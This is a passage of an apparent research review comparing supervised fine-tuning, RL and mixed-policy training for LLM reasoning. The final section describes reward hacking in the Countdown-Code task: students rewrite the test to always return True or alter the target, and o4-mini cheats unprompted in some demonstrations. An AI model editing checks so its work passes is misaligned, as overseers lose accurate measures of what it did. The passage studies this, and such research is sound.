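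LUFFY's training curves show the student imitating its teacher early and becoming more independent later. The student's outputs first grew towards the length of DeepSeek-R1's, and its training reward dipped as it adjusted. As more of its own attempts succeeded, its reward overtook that of on-policy RL. On the benchmarks, LUFFY's solutions averaged 2,832 tokens, compared with 4,646 for the SFT model. On-policy RL lost nearly all its entropy within about 200 steps, while LUFFY kept more throughout.

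Demonstrations helped most clearly with a weaker student, Llama-3.1-8B. Yan and colleagues trained it on an easy set of 7,300 problems, which DeepSeek-R1 had solved within 2,000 tokens, and on a harder set of 25,400, which R1 had solved within 4,000. On-policy RL worked on the easy set, but its training reward fell to zero on the harder one. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both. Demonstrations can therefore teach a student to earn reward on problems where it can't learn from its own attempts. The resulting skill was modest, though. After training on the easy set, Llama averaged 13.2% on the six mathematics benchmarks with LUFFY and 9.6% with on-policy RL, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 17.1%.

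### Four other ways to mix

ReLIFT runs ordinary RL, collects the problems the student usually fails, and occasionally takes an SFT step on correct solutions to them. SRFT trains on an SFT loss and an RL objective together, with weights based on the student's entropy. Prefix-RFT gives the student the beginning of a teacher's solution and lets it write the rest. HPT applies SFT to problems where the student's average reward is at or below a threshold, and GRPO to all others.

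All four methods appeared to improve on the standard ones. *SRFT*, for example, reports a gain of 9.0% over RL without demonstrations on five mathematics benchmarks, and ReLIFT's developers reported that it scored higher than SFT-then-RL and LUFFY.

With a faulty reward, the four designs would probably behave differently. ReLIFT and HPT bring in the teacher when the student fails, so a student with a reliable exploit would see few demonstrations or none. SRFT keeps imitating. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, give the weight of its SFT loss as

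$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}$$

where H is the student's entropy. The weight is largest when the student is most certain of its output, including when it is certain of an exploit. The mathematics experiments could not test this, because they offered no exploit to learn.

### Two bugs in the baselines

In April 2026 a reanalysis traced the apparent advantage of mixed-policy training to two bugs in widely used training software. Both bugs made SFT models worse, which also weakened SFT-then-RL because it starts from those models.

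The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library used by many training programs. To save memory, developers often split a batch of training data into small pieces, compute a gradient for each piece and add up the gradients before updating the model. They can save more memory by moving part of this work from the graphics processor to the CPU. With that option on, DeepSpeed copied only the first piece's gradient to the CPU. *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the note that accompanies the correction, confirms that the software effectively dropped the gradients of later pieces. Much of each batch could therefore have no effect on the model, and DeepSpeed gave no error message.

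The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework built on DeepSpeed. It gave the wrong weights to the losses from different pieces of a batch. This bug had a smaller effect and also made training less stable. After the researchers fixed both bugs, SFT performed about as well in OpenRLHF as in verl, a framework with independently written SFT code.

The bugs entered the published comparisons in several ways. Yan and colleagues used OpenRLHF for their SFT models but built LUFFY on verl, so the bugs weakened the SFT models and did not affect LUFFY. The Prefix-RFT paper took its SFT baselines from the LUFFY paper. ReLIFT's developers used LLaMA-Factory, another framework that relied on the faulty DeepSpeed code. The problem with the SRFT baseline was instead a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers. The diagnosis for ReLIFT and HPT is partly an assumption because their developers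 did not publish every SFT setting.

### The corrected scores

The next table compares average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | LUFFY paper, 2025 | Reanalysis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| SFT-then-RL | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |
| SRFT, the best mixed-policy method | – | 53.2 |

With the bugs fixed, SFT alone beat LUFFY's published score, and SFT-then-RL beat every mixed-policy method in the comparison. SFT-then-RL's average on the three non-mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 44.8 in the LUFFY paper to 59.9 in the reanalysis. Yan and colleagues had taken the lower score as a sign that SFT teaches rigid, superficial imitation. SRFT still scored highest on these benchmarks, with an average of 62.5, so mixed-policy training may keep an advantage on material unlike the training problems.

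The 3.8-point lead over SRFT in mathematics calls for some caution. LUFFY's score differs by the same amount between the original paper and the reanalysis, so differences in training and testing can change a result that much. They don't as easily explain the gap of nearly 11 points between SFT-then-RL and the reproduced LUFFY.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was far larger. Across five of the benchmarks, SFT averaged 33.9 and SFT-then-RL averaged 43.7, while the mixed-policy methods ranged from 14.4 for LUFFY to 21.5 for HPT. The scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT came from their own papers, which used a different prompt format, but the format is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between HPT and SFT-then-RL.

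The training curves suggest why Llama benefited so much from a separate SFT stage. After SFT, it earned about 60% of the available reward at the start of RL, so most groups of rollouts probably contained some successes. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it never earned more than 30% in 500 steps. Under those methods, the student had to learn to solve the problems while most of its own attempts failed and provided little information. Yan and colleagues' result on the harder set is still valid, since the student did learn with LUFFY where it could not with on-policy RL, but a proper SFT stage gets the student past the period of mostly failed attempts much faster.

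Extra computation does not explain the advantage of SFT-then-RL either. A shortened version, with 50 RL steps instead of 500 and five times the learning rate, averaged 55.6 in mathematics, 1.4 points below the full run and 2.4 above SRFT. Including SFT, it took about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT.

SFT-then-RL and LUFFY differ in how much they train on demonstrations, as well as when. Yan and colleagues' SFT made three passes over the demonstrations with a learning rate of 0.00005. LUFFY used about 64,000 demonstrations in total, each mixed with seven rollouts, with a learning rate of 0.000001. SFT showed the student twice as many demonstrations at 50 times the learning rate. Some of the advantage of SFT-then-RL may come from this heavier training on demonstrations, in which case it is weak evidence about whether demonstrations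 work better before RL or during it.

### How much data each method received

Ding and colleagues had already found in December 2025 that SFT-then-RL beats LUFFY, SRFT and HPT. Their main student was Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, and they used a different mix of mathematics problems, so their scores are not comparable with those above. LUFFY levelled off at 72.7 and RL without demonstrations at 74.3, while SFT reached 76.9 and SFT-then-RL reached 78.1. LUFFY and HPT learned efficiently when they started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the specialised model that most papers in this area use, but HPT lost this advantage on the general-purpose model.

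The comparison was uneven, because SFT had 889,000 demonstrations and the mixed-policy methods had 37,000. Ding and colleagues reply that more data would not have helped the mixed-policy methods, because their runs levelled off or became unstable within one pass through the data. Their smallest SFT run supports this argument, since it reached about 73.8, slightly above LUFFY, with only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, SFT on the same 1,000 examples scored 24.0, against 8.5 for LUFFY and 12.2 for HPT. Those RL runs were short, at most 200 steps, but the mixed-policy methods still had 37 times as many demonstrations available.

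### Mixing after a sound SFT stage

The reanalysis compared mixed-policy training with SFT-then-RL as alternatives, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not combine them. A student could first go through proper SFT, then see demonstrations again during RL. This is the most interesting combination for steering because SFT gives the student a good start, and the demonstrations during RL provide a way to counter an exploit that appears later.

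Ding and colleagues ran SRFT on a model that SFT had already trained to saturation, and training still didn't become stable. This is evidence against SRFT specifically, whose objective combines four terms. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) also puts a mixed-policy stage after SFT, but to teach a model new facts. A student's rollouts often don't contain a fact it has yet to learn, so demonstrations serve a different purpose there than in mathematics.

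*LAPO* (2026) offers indirect support for maintaining the teacher's influence during RL. It averages the student's logits with those of a fixed SFT model whenever text is generated, rather than adding demonstrations to the batches. On the MATH dataset, the combination was 7 to 15% more accurate than ordinary GRPO that started from the same SFT model and had a KL penalty, and it also beat GRPO without the penalty. The paper suggests that the GRPO student drifts from the SFT model and forgets what it learned there. If so, the benefits of a good starting model can fade during RL even when the reward is sound. However, the test scored the two models combined, so some of the gain may come from the SFT model's direct contribution to each answer.

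In *Sequential Beats Joint*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result for on-policy distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's token probabilities on its own text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on logic puzzles and mathematics, using distillation and RL either together or one after the other. On the puzzles, distillation followed by RL averaged 80.6%, compared with 68.9% for the best joint method. In mathematics, the sequence did not significantly outperform the strongest alternatives. Li and colleagues conclude that the two signals interfere in joint training because they push some of the same parameters in conflicting directions.

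They also found that the later RL stage mostly made the student more reliable at solutions the teacher already supported, with little exploration beyond them. This hints that a student can keep relying on its teacher's strategies after the teacher's guidance ends. However, distillation gives a student much denser guidance than a fixed set of demonstrations does. The rewards in these puzzles were also sound, so the student had no incentive to abandon those strategies for a shortcut.

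### Later methods and the old baselines

New papers were still using the faulty numbers six months after the reanalysis. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) presented a method that begins with complete demonstrations, then gives the student shorter and shorter openings of the teacher's reasoning to finish. If the finished solution is wrong, the method replaces it with the teacher's full solution. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MOER averaged 49.1 on the six mathematics benchmarks, which Zhong and colleagues describe as the best result among mixed-policy methods.

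Zhong and colleagues report 44.1 for SFT and 48.2 for SFT-then-RL. These scores match the LUFFY paper's on every benchmark, and Zhong and colleagues do not cite the reanalysis. MOER's 49.1 is about 3 points below the corrected score for SFT alone and about 8 below the corrected score for SFT-then-RL. *GAC* (May 2026), which adjusts the balance between SFT and RL during training, lists LUFFY, SRFT, HPT and CHORD as recent rivals but does not list SFT-then-RL among its baselines. No direct rebuttal of the reanalysis seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

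Zhong and colleagues retrained the mixed-policy methods themselves. LUFFY averaged 48.4, ReLIFT 48.6, CHORD 45.2 and Prefix-RFT 44.3. MOER's lead over ReLIFT is only half a point, which is small given that three different groups have reported scores of 50.1, 48.4 and 46.3 for LUFFY. MOER's advantage in stability is more convincing. When the student made four updates from each set of rollouts instead of two, LUFFY collapsed partway through training and MOER did not. LUFFY also collapsed on a 14-billion-parameter student. Zhong and colleagues attribute LUFFY's instability to the lack of clipping on its rollouts, although removing that clipping had raised its score in the original paper.

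Another method in their comparison, TRAPO, also gives the student the opening of a teacher's solution, and in some groups half of the eight attempts contained teacher text. Its training collapsed early, and it averaged 2.0. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to overly aggressive teaching. In the three-option model, a group that is half demonstrations can withstand an exploit, however large its lead. TRAPO's failure suggests that a language model may become unstable well before the demo ratio gets that high, although changes to the objective might prevent this.

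MOER would have its own weakness if the reward were faulty. It trains on any completion that passes the checker, together with the teacher's opening. If the student finished an honest opening with an exploit that passed the checker, MOER would reinforce both as a correct solution.

### Why a higher score does not identify a strategy

A benchmark score alone cannot show whether training steered a student toward a better strategy or improved its success with the strategies it already used. Suppose a student uses two strategies equally often, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 30%, so it scores 45%. Training could raise those success rates to 72% and 42% without changing how often the student uses each strategy, which would bring the score to 57%. Steering the student to use the better strategy 90% of the time, with both success rates unchanged, would also give 57%.

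Scores also depend on things that have little to do with how a student reasons. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with LUFFY, scored 2.7% on ARC-Challenge and 1.0% on GPQA, two multiple-choice science benchmarks on which guessing gets about 25%. The same model scored 60.7% on MMLU-Pro, which is also multiple choice. It had most likely stopped giving its answers in a form the grader could read. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.2% on ARC-Challenge and 11.1% on GPQA before any training, also below chance, so part of its large improvement there may come from better formatting.

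Which method scores higher can also depend on the number of attempts allowed per problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) ran SFT and RL side by side and averaged their updates. Compared with models trained with SFT or RL alone, the resulting model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, but less likely to solve it on the first try. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, Zhong and colleagues found that SFT did slightly better than MOER and LUFFY with up to 16 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, MOER solved 66.7% and SFT 60.5%, a difference of about two problems. These results suggest that training methods differ in how many kinds of solution the student can still produce, but a student can also solve more problems by making fewer mistakes with the same approach.

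These experiments give even less evidence about exploits, because the experiments were designed to exclude them. When Zhong and colleagues extended MOER to programming, they removed the test cases from the prompts to prevent reward hacking. SFT-then-RL's higher scores therefore don't show whether it would prevent reward hacking in a student model better than mixing would.

To find out what a student has learned from its teacher, researchers have to examine its solutions. Yan and colleagues did so in a limited way, comparing the students' solutions to 1,000 new problems with DeepSeek-R1's using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. On a scale from 0 to 100, the on-policy student scored 8.8, LUFFY 44.8 and the SFT model 57.5. Demonstrations clearly changed what LUFFY's student wrote, by far more than its 4.6-point gain in mathematics over on-policy RL would suggest.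 But the wording of a solution can change without its method changing, and vice versa, so separating strategy from style requires counting specific reasoning behaviours, such as checking an answer or going back to try another approach.

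## Experiments that record which reasoning habits are acquired

Some reasoning habits, such as checking an answer or abandoning a failed approach, are visible in a model's text, so researchers can count them before and after training. Most of the experiments below change what a model learns before RL, as SFT-then-RL does, and then observe which habits remain after RL.

### Backtracking in a number game

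Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models are about the same size, and both started with low scores. After 250 steps of identical RL, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

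To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues had another model count four behaviours in the solutions: *verification* (checking a result), *backtracking* (dropping an approach that isn't working), *subgoal setting* (aiming for an intermediate number first) and *backward chaining* (working back from the target). Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama before training, and its scores rose as verification and backtracking became more common. Llama showed little of either throughout training. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B generally showed more of the four behaviours than the small Llama, but still rarely backtracked.

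Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that the habits caused the gains. The next experiment changed Llama's habits directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown games under instructions to use only certain behaviours. Before RL, the students imitated 1,000 of these solutions, a step that Gandhi and colleagues call priming. One set of solutions used backtracking alone, three combined it with one other behaviour, and one used all four. Two control sets had no reasoning; one left that part empty, and the other filled it with placeholder text as long as the solutions in the set with all four behaviours.

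After priming on the behaviour sets, Llama improved greatly during RL and matched or exceeded Qwen. With the control sets it stayed at about 30–35%, so longer outputs alone do not explain the gain. Priming could also do harm, as when Qwen imitated solutions with empty reasoning and then stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown on its own.

Surprisingly, Llama did just as well after RL when every solution in the four-behaviour set reached a wrong answer as when the solutions were correct. The student evidently took the habits from the demonstrations and learned from the reward which answers were right. This may not carry over to mixed-policy training. In a group like LUFFY's, a demonstration with a wrong answer has a negative advantage whenever any rollout succeeds, so the update would push the student away from the text that helped it here. To use such a demonstration, a developer would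 need an imitation loss that ignores reward.

After the student had imitated demonstrations of all four behaviours, backtracking and verification became more common during RL, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But either of the declining behaviours survived RL when the demonstrations paired it only with backtracking. So whether a habit lasts can depend on which other habits the teacher demonstrates, as one would expect if habits compete for reward.

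All five behaviour sets include backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification or subgoal setting would have been enough without it. The control sets also contain no reasoning at all, so comparing against them is a weak test of particular habits. Gandhi and colleagues used a better control in a further experiment. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the four behaviours and others that mostly lacked them, and had a model rewrite both kinds as questions with reasoning and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on one kind or the other, using 8.3 million tokens in each case. After RL, the Llama trained on the pages with the behaviours performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little, so ordinary mathematical reasoning was not enough without these habits.

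Counting behaviours in text can miss those the model doesn't write out. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found one that worked. A count of explicit remarks would show verification declining, although the model was presumably still comparing each result with the target.

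### Right answers from reasoning that doesn't support them

A model can also earn reward by memorising answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured *reasoning faithfulness*, which is whether a solution's steps logically support its final answer. They ran GRPO on as few as eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 training steps and had gained 10.8 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark by then. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 training steps to do the same and gained 29.7 points. The Llama models often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not justify them. Their outputs were also more varied than Qwen's, so a student model can produce varied solutions without having learned sound strategies.

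Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on the same prompts in two ways, using either solutions that spelled out the reasoning or final solutions only. The explicit reasoning made the student's steps more faithful and its training reward rise more slowly. RL then produced skills that transferred to new problems, even when it used few training problems, partly wrong rewards, or rewards computed from the model's own outputs. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not have this effect.

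This is good evidence that demonstrations before RL can shift a student from one way of earning reward to another. Memorisation resembles an exploit in that it earns training reward without the intended skill. But a memorised answer doesn't help with other problems, so a large training set puts pressure on the student to learn a more general method. Overwriting the tests works on every problem, so a student that has discovered it is under no such pressure to change.

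### Three teachers' formats in one model

Researchers usually don't know what a model was pretrained on, which makes it hard to trace a habit to its source. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining models of 150 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch. Besides general mathematical text, the training data included up to three large sets of worked solutions, each written by a different teacher model. GPT-3.5 wrote short programs, Mixtral wrote programs in another format, and Llama 3.1 wrote solutions in prose. Each set has distinctive features, such as tags or a comment that repeats the question, so Zhao and colleagues could tell which teacher's format a model was using.

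They then ran RL on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. In nearly every run, the student soon used one teacher's format almost exclusively. For the small model trained on all three sets, this happened within the first pass through the problems and coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. The next table shows that neither the most common format nor the most accurate one always became dominant.

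| Student and worked solutions in pretraining | Formats before RL | Format after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, all three teachers | mixed | GPT-3.5 programs |
| 150 million, GPT-3.5 and four copies of Mixtral's set | 62% Mixtral, 28% GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 programs |
| 150 million, GPT-3.5 and eight copies of Mixtral's set | similar to the row above, GPT-3.5 more accurate | Mixtral programs |
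| 1 billion, all three teachers | prose rarest, GPT-3.5 programs more accurate | prose |

The softmax race between strategies can explain the second row, because a much rarer strategy can still gain on a common one if it is modestly more accurate. If the 10% of attempts in neither format all fail, GPT-3.5's programs start to gain on Mixtral's once their success rate is about 9% higher in relative terms, for example 22% compared with 20%.

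The third row is harder to explain, because doubling the Mixtral data hardly changed the starting proportions but reversed the outcome. The student was also less accurate than the one in the second row, and Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of RL. The accuracy advantage may have been too small in that run, or the extra data may have made the Mixtral format easier to reinforce in ways not visible in the starting proportions.

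The last row contradicts the simple model, in which success rates are fixed and a format that is both rarer and less accurate than the best one can never overtake it. Success rates must therefore have changed during training, or updates on one kind of solution must have affected the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose. For a developer who adds demonstrations, a strategy's prospects therefore depend partly on how much the student can improve at it. An honest strategy with a mediocre initial success rate might still win if the student improves at it before an exploit becomes dominant.

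When Zhao and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the small student still preferred GPT-3.5's programs but kept writing some solutions in prose, with about the same final accuracy. Training with GRPO also converged on one format, but was less stable than with PPO, which most of the runs used. *Expert iteration*, which fine-tunes the original model on its own correct solutions, produced only a mild shift. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to restarting every round from the original model.

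A student's choice of format only partly reflects its strategy. Writing a program rather than prose changes how the student calculates, but the difference between the two program formats is partly cosmetic. In a student pretrained on GPT-3.5's programs alone, RL also led the student to settle on trivial conventions, such as which quotation marks to use around a comment. RL can make any feature that regularly accompanies success more common, whether or not the feature contributes to it.

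### The variety of solutions after RL and SFT

Another way to record change is to count how many different solutions a model produces. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) compared published models at three sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each size included a base model, one trained with RL, one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and one trained with SFT and then RL. Each model wrote 256 solutions to every problem from three mathematics competitions. The researchers measured how many short character sequences each pair of solutions shared, grouped similar solutions, and counted the groups separately for correct and incorrect answers.

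RL greatly reduced the number of incorrect groups and also reduced the number of correct ones, whether it started from a base model or an SFT model. SFT increased the number of correct groups, but many incorrect ones remained. The 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern on programming problems. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by RL works well because SFT adds new routes to the answer and RL then removes the wrong ones.

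The counts depend on how many of the 256 solutions are right. A more accurate model has more correct solutions to sort and will usually have fewer groups of mistakes, so part of the apparent expansion under SFT may come from higher accuracy alone. The loss of correct groups under RL is more convincing because it occurred even though accuracy rose.

A second analysis looked at individual steps. Matsutani and colleagues split the solutions into sentences and sorted the sentences from all four models into 2,000 clusters by meaning. They then treated each solution as a path from cluster to cluster and ranked the clusters by how often a model visited them. The frequency X of the cluster with rank R roughly followed

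$$\log_{10}X(R)=\alpha-\beta R$$

so a larger β means that a model relies on fewer kinds of step. RL increased β by a factor of about 2.5, and SFT reduced it to about a third. Two other measures, based on how clusters connect to one another, changed in the same way.

Both kinds of training also produced more loops, in which a solution returns to a kind of step it has already taken. Checking and backtracking should produce such loops. But the RL and SFT models had similar proportions of loops despite large differences in accuracy, so the presence of loops does not explain how well a model solves problems.

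Matsutani and colleagues also did not control for differences in training data. The SFT models imitated a far stronger teacher, while the RL models had only their own attempts, so some of the expansion may come from this teacher rather than from SFT as a method. The grouping depends on wording, so two solutions that use the same method can fall into different groups. Even so, the pattern helps explain why demonstrations before RL can fail to steer a student. Imitation adds routes without reliably removing the old ones, and RL then narrows the selection according to reward. If the reward accepts an exploit, the exploit can survive this narrowing.

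### Why on-policy RL stays close to its starting model

If several strategies earn full reward, on-policy RL may favour those that require the least change to the model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) developed this idea in *RL's Razor*, a study of forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, using SFT in some runs and GRPO in others, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks. At the same performance on the new task, the SFT models had lost much more of their earlier ability than the RL models. GRPO used no KL penalty, so no explicit term kept the RL models near their starting point.

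A small network was trained on a toy task with many equally good solutions. It had to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. SFT taught the network one arbitrary set of correct labels, while RL left it free to choose among them. The RL-trained network stayed closer to the starting model. Across both methods, the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models.

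Forgetting depended more on how far the training data lay from the student's existing behaviour than on where the data came from. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the network on the correct labels closest to its starting behaviour, it forgot even less than with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. Both results show that SFT itself was not the cause of the forgetting.

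One experiment compared four objectives on the chemistry questions to find out which part of RL keeps a model close to its starting point. GRPO and a simpler on-policy method, which reinforced correct answers and ignored wrong ones, both stayed close. SFT and an offline method that learned from wrong answers moved further away. The important factor was evidently sampling from the student itself, rather than learning from mistakes.

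Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, RL converges to

$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the starting policy, P* the set of policies that always earn the reward, and Π the set of policies that the model can represent. The proof treats each update as two operations, which are to keep the successful samples and to fit the policy to them. Discarding failures leaves the odds between successful strategies unchanged. A student that starts with 2% honest solutions, 1% exploits and 97% failures would therefore end with two honest solutions for every exploit.

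The softmax model instead predicts a ratio of 50 to 1 from the same start, once 99% of attempts pass. The results of Zhao and colleagues' experiments are closer to the softmax model's predictions. If RL only discarded failures, GPT-3.5's programs would have to be about 20 times as accurate as Mixtral's to rise from 28% to 90% of outputs. The theorem therefore predicts the final mix of strategies poorly, although the measurements still show that on-policy RL makes smaller changes than ordinary SFT.

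Closeness to the starting model is also a weak defence against exploits. In the same example, the closest policy that always passes has a divergence of 3.5 nats, compared with 3.9 for a fully honest policy and 4.6 for one that always exploits. A preference for small changes would slightly favour the honest policy over the exploiting one here, but only because honest solutions were more common at the start.

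### What changes when off-policy data are added

Shenfeld and colleagues did not study algorithms that mix off-policy data into online training, so any conclusion about demonstrations in RL batches is an inference from their results. A teacher's solutions can pull the student further from its starting point than its own rollouts would, which would probably cause more forgetting. How much it forgets should depend on the demonstrations chosen, since SFT caused little forgetting when its labels were close to the student's own behaviour.

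This conflicts with steering, because changing a model's strategy requires some divergence. Moving a strategy from 1% of outputs to nearly all of them requires a divergence of at least about 4.6, and moving it from one in a million requires almost 14. A developer can't avoid this divergence but can avoid adding to it with unfamiliar wording. The best demonstrations would use the new strategy and otherwise resemble the student's own solutions. Joint decoding, as in PICO, would not produce them, because it also limits changes of strategy.

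None of the experiments in this section both keeps demonstrations in the batches during RL and counts the resulting habits. The comparison of LUFFY's wording with DeepSeek-R1's comes closer, but it measures shared phrases rather than reasoning habits. Researchers could test this directly on Countdown by including backtracking solutions in the RL batches of an unprimed Llama, counting how often it backtracks in its own rollouts, and then removing the demonstrations to see whether the habit lasts.

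### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained from the same base, one with a demonstration stage and one without. R1-Zero, the model without demonstrations, went straight from pretraining to GRPO, with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often during these reflections.

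R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, Guo and colleagues therefore began with SFT on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, followed by RL, a second round of SFT and a second round of RL. The table shows percentage scores at four points. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, and IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions.

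| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | R1 after first RL | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The first demonstrations coincided with a large improvement in following instructions. Mathematics scores in the same column were lower, but this compares a model before RL with one that had completed it, so it does not show that imitation damaged reasoning. The CNMO result is more suggestive of damage, because R1 still scored 9.3 points below R1-Zero after all its training.

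The demonstrations may have limited what R1 discovered. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero without demonstrations because of this risk. A longer version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds that human solutions often leave out reflection and verification. The controlled Countdown experiments support the concern more narrowly, since Qwen stopped exploring useful habits after it imitated solutions that contained no reasoning.

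But much else differed between the two models:

- R1 also earned reward for keeping its reasoning in one language, which slightly reduced its performance.
- R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per solution from step 8,200 onwards, and its scores jumped when the limit rose. The limit in R1's first RL stage was 32,768.
- R1's second round of SFT used about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning solutions, mostly sampled from R1 itself after its first RL stage and filtered for correctness and readability.
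- R1's final RL stage added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, computed by other models.

Any of these could have changed R1's habits or its CNMO score, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the first demonstrations. R1-Zero had also been exposed to a teacher's influence. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models and a large amount of mathematical and programming text with worked reasoning. R1-Zero may have learned to check its work because training amplified patterns it had already read, just as the students in *Echo Chamber* amplified their teachers' formats.

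## Experiments with rewards that can be exploited

Most experiments on reasoning habits reward only correct answers, so the student has little to gain from cheating. Testing whether demonstrations can keep a student from cheating requires a task with a loophole and an exact way to detect when the student exploits it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues build such a task from the number game Countdown.

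### Two files and two rewards

The student receives two short Python files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for an expression. `test.py` contains a function that checks whether the expression uses each number exactly once and reaches the target. The student must return both files, so it can edit either. The prompt says that the student will earn reward only if the test passes and the format is right, but it does not forbid changes to the test.

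The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An attempt that earns the proxy reward but not the true one counts as an exploit. A student can exploit the proxy reward by rewriting the checking function to always return "True", or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. Without demonstrations, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the task. The other six got better at the game itself.

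### An exploit learned from 1.2% of the demonstrations

The next experiment added an SFT stage. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter a teacher's output. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes cheated without being asked to, and about 1.2% of the demonstrations that passed (roughly 190) were exploits.

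The models that had stayed honest under RL alone then imitated these demonstrations and went through the same RL. They still cheated in almost none of their attempts when RL began, but within 100 steps several had learned to exploit the task. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Their true reward fell, so they were giving up honest solutions they had been able to find. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

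This result is compatible with the three-option model, in which the rarer of two equally rewarded strategies loses ground, because that model describes a single prompt and Countdown problems differ in difficulty. On a problem that the student cannot solve, only an exploit earns any reward. If the student cheats on such a problem 1.2% of the time, about 9% of groups of eight attempts contain an exploit, and when the other seven attempts fail, the exploit's advantage is about +2.6. The demonstrations may have made this worse, because o4-mini cheated on the problems it found too hard and the student could learn to do the same.

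Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for exploits to gain on honest solutions. Let s_C, s_E and s_F be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct solutions, exploits and failures, and let q be the exploits' share of all rewarded attempts. Under exact gradient ascent with a fixed grader, that share grows whenever

$$(s_E-s_C)\cdot(s_C-s_F)+q\,\lVert s_E-s_C\rVert^2>0$$

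The second term is never negative and, other things being equal, grows with q, so exploits tend to reinforce themselves. The first term is positive if changes that make correct solutions more likely relative to failures also make exploits more likely relative to correct solutions. In the three-option model, the terms are −1 and 2q, so exploits gain only once they make up more than half of the rewarded attempts. In a language model, the first term can be positive or close to zero, and then even a rare exploit can spread. This can happen when problems differ in difficulty, because a student that already solves nearly all the easy ones has little room to increase its honest solutions but can still increase its exploits on the hard ones.

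That explains how the student starts using exploits on hard problems. For true reward to fall, the student must also have started using them on problems it could solve.

### The share of cheating demonstrations

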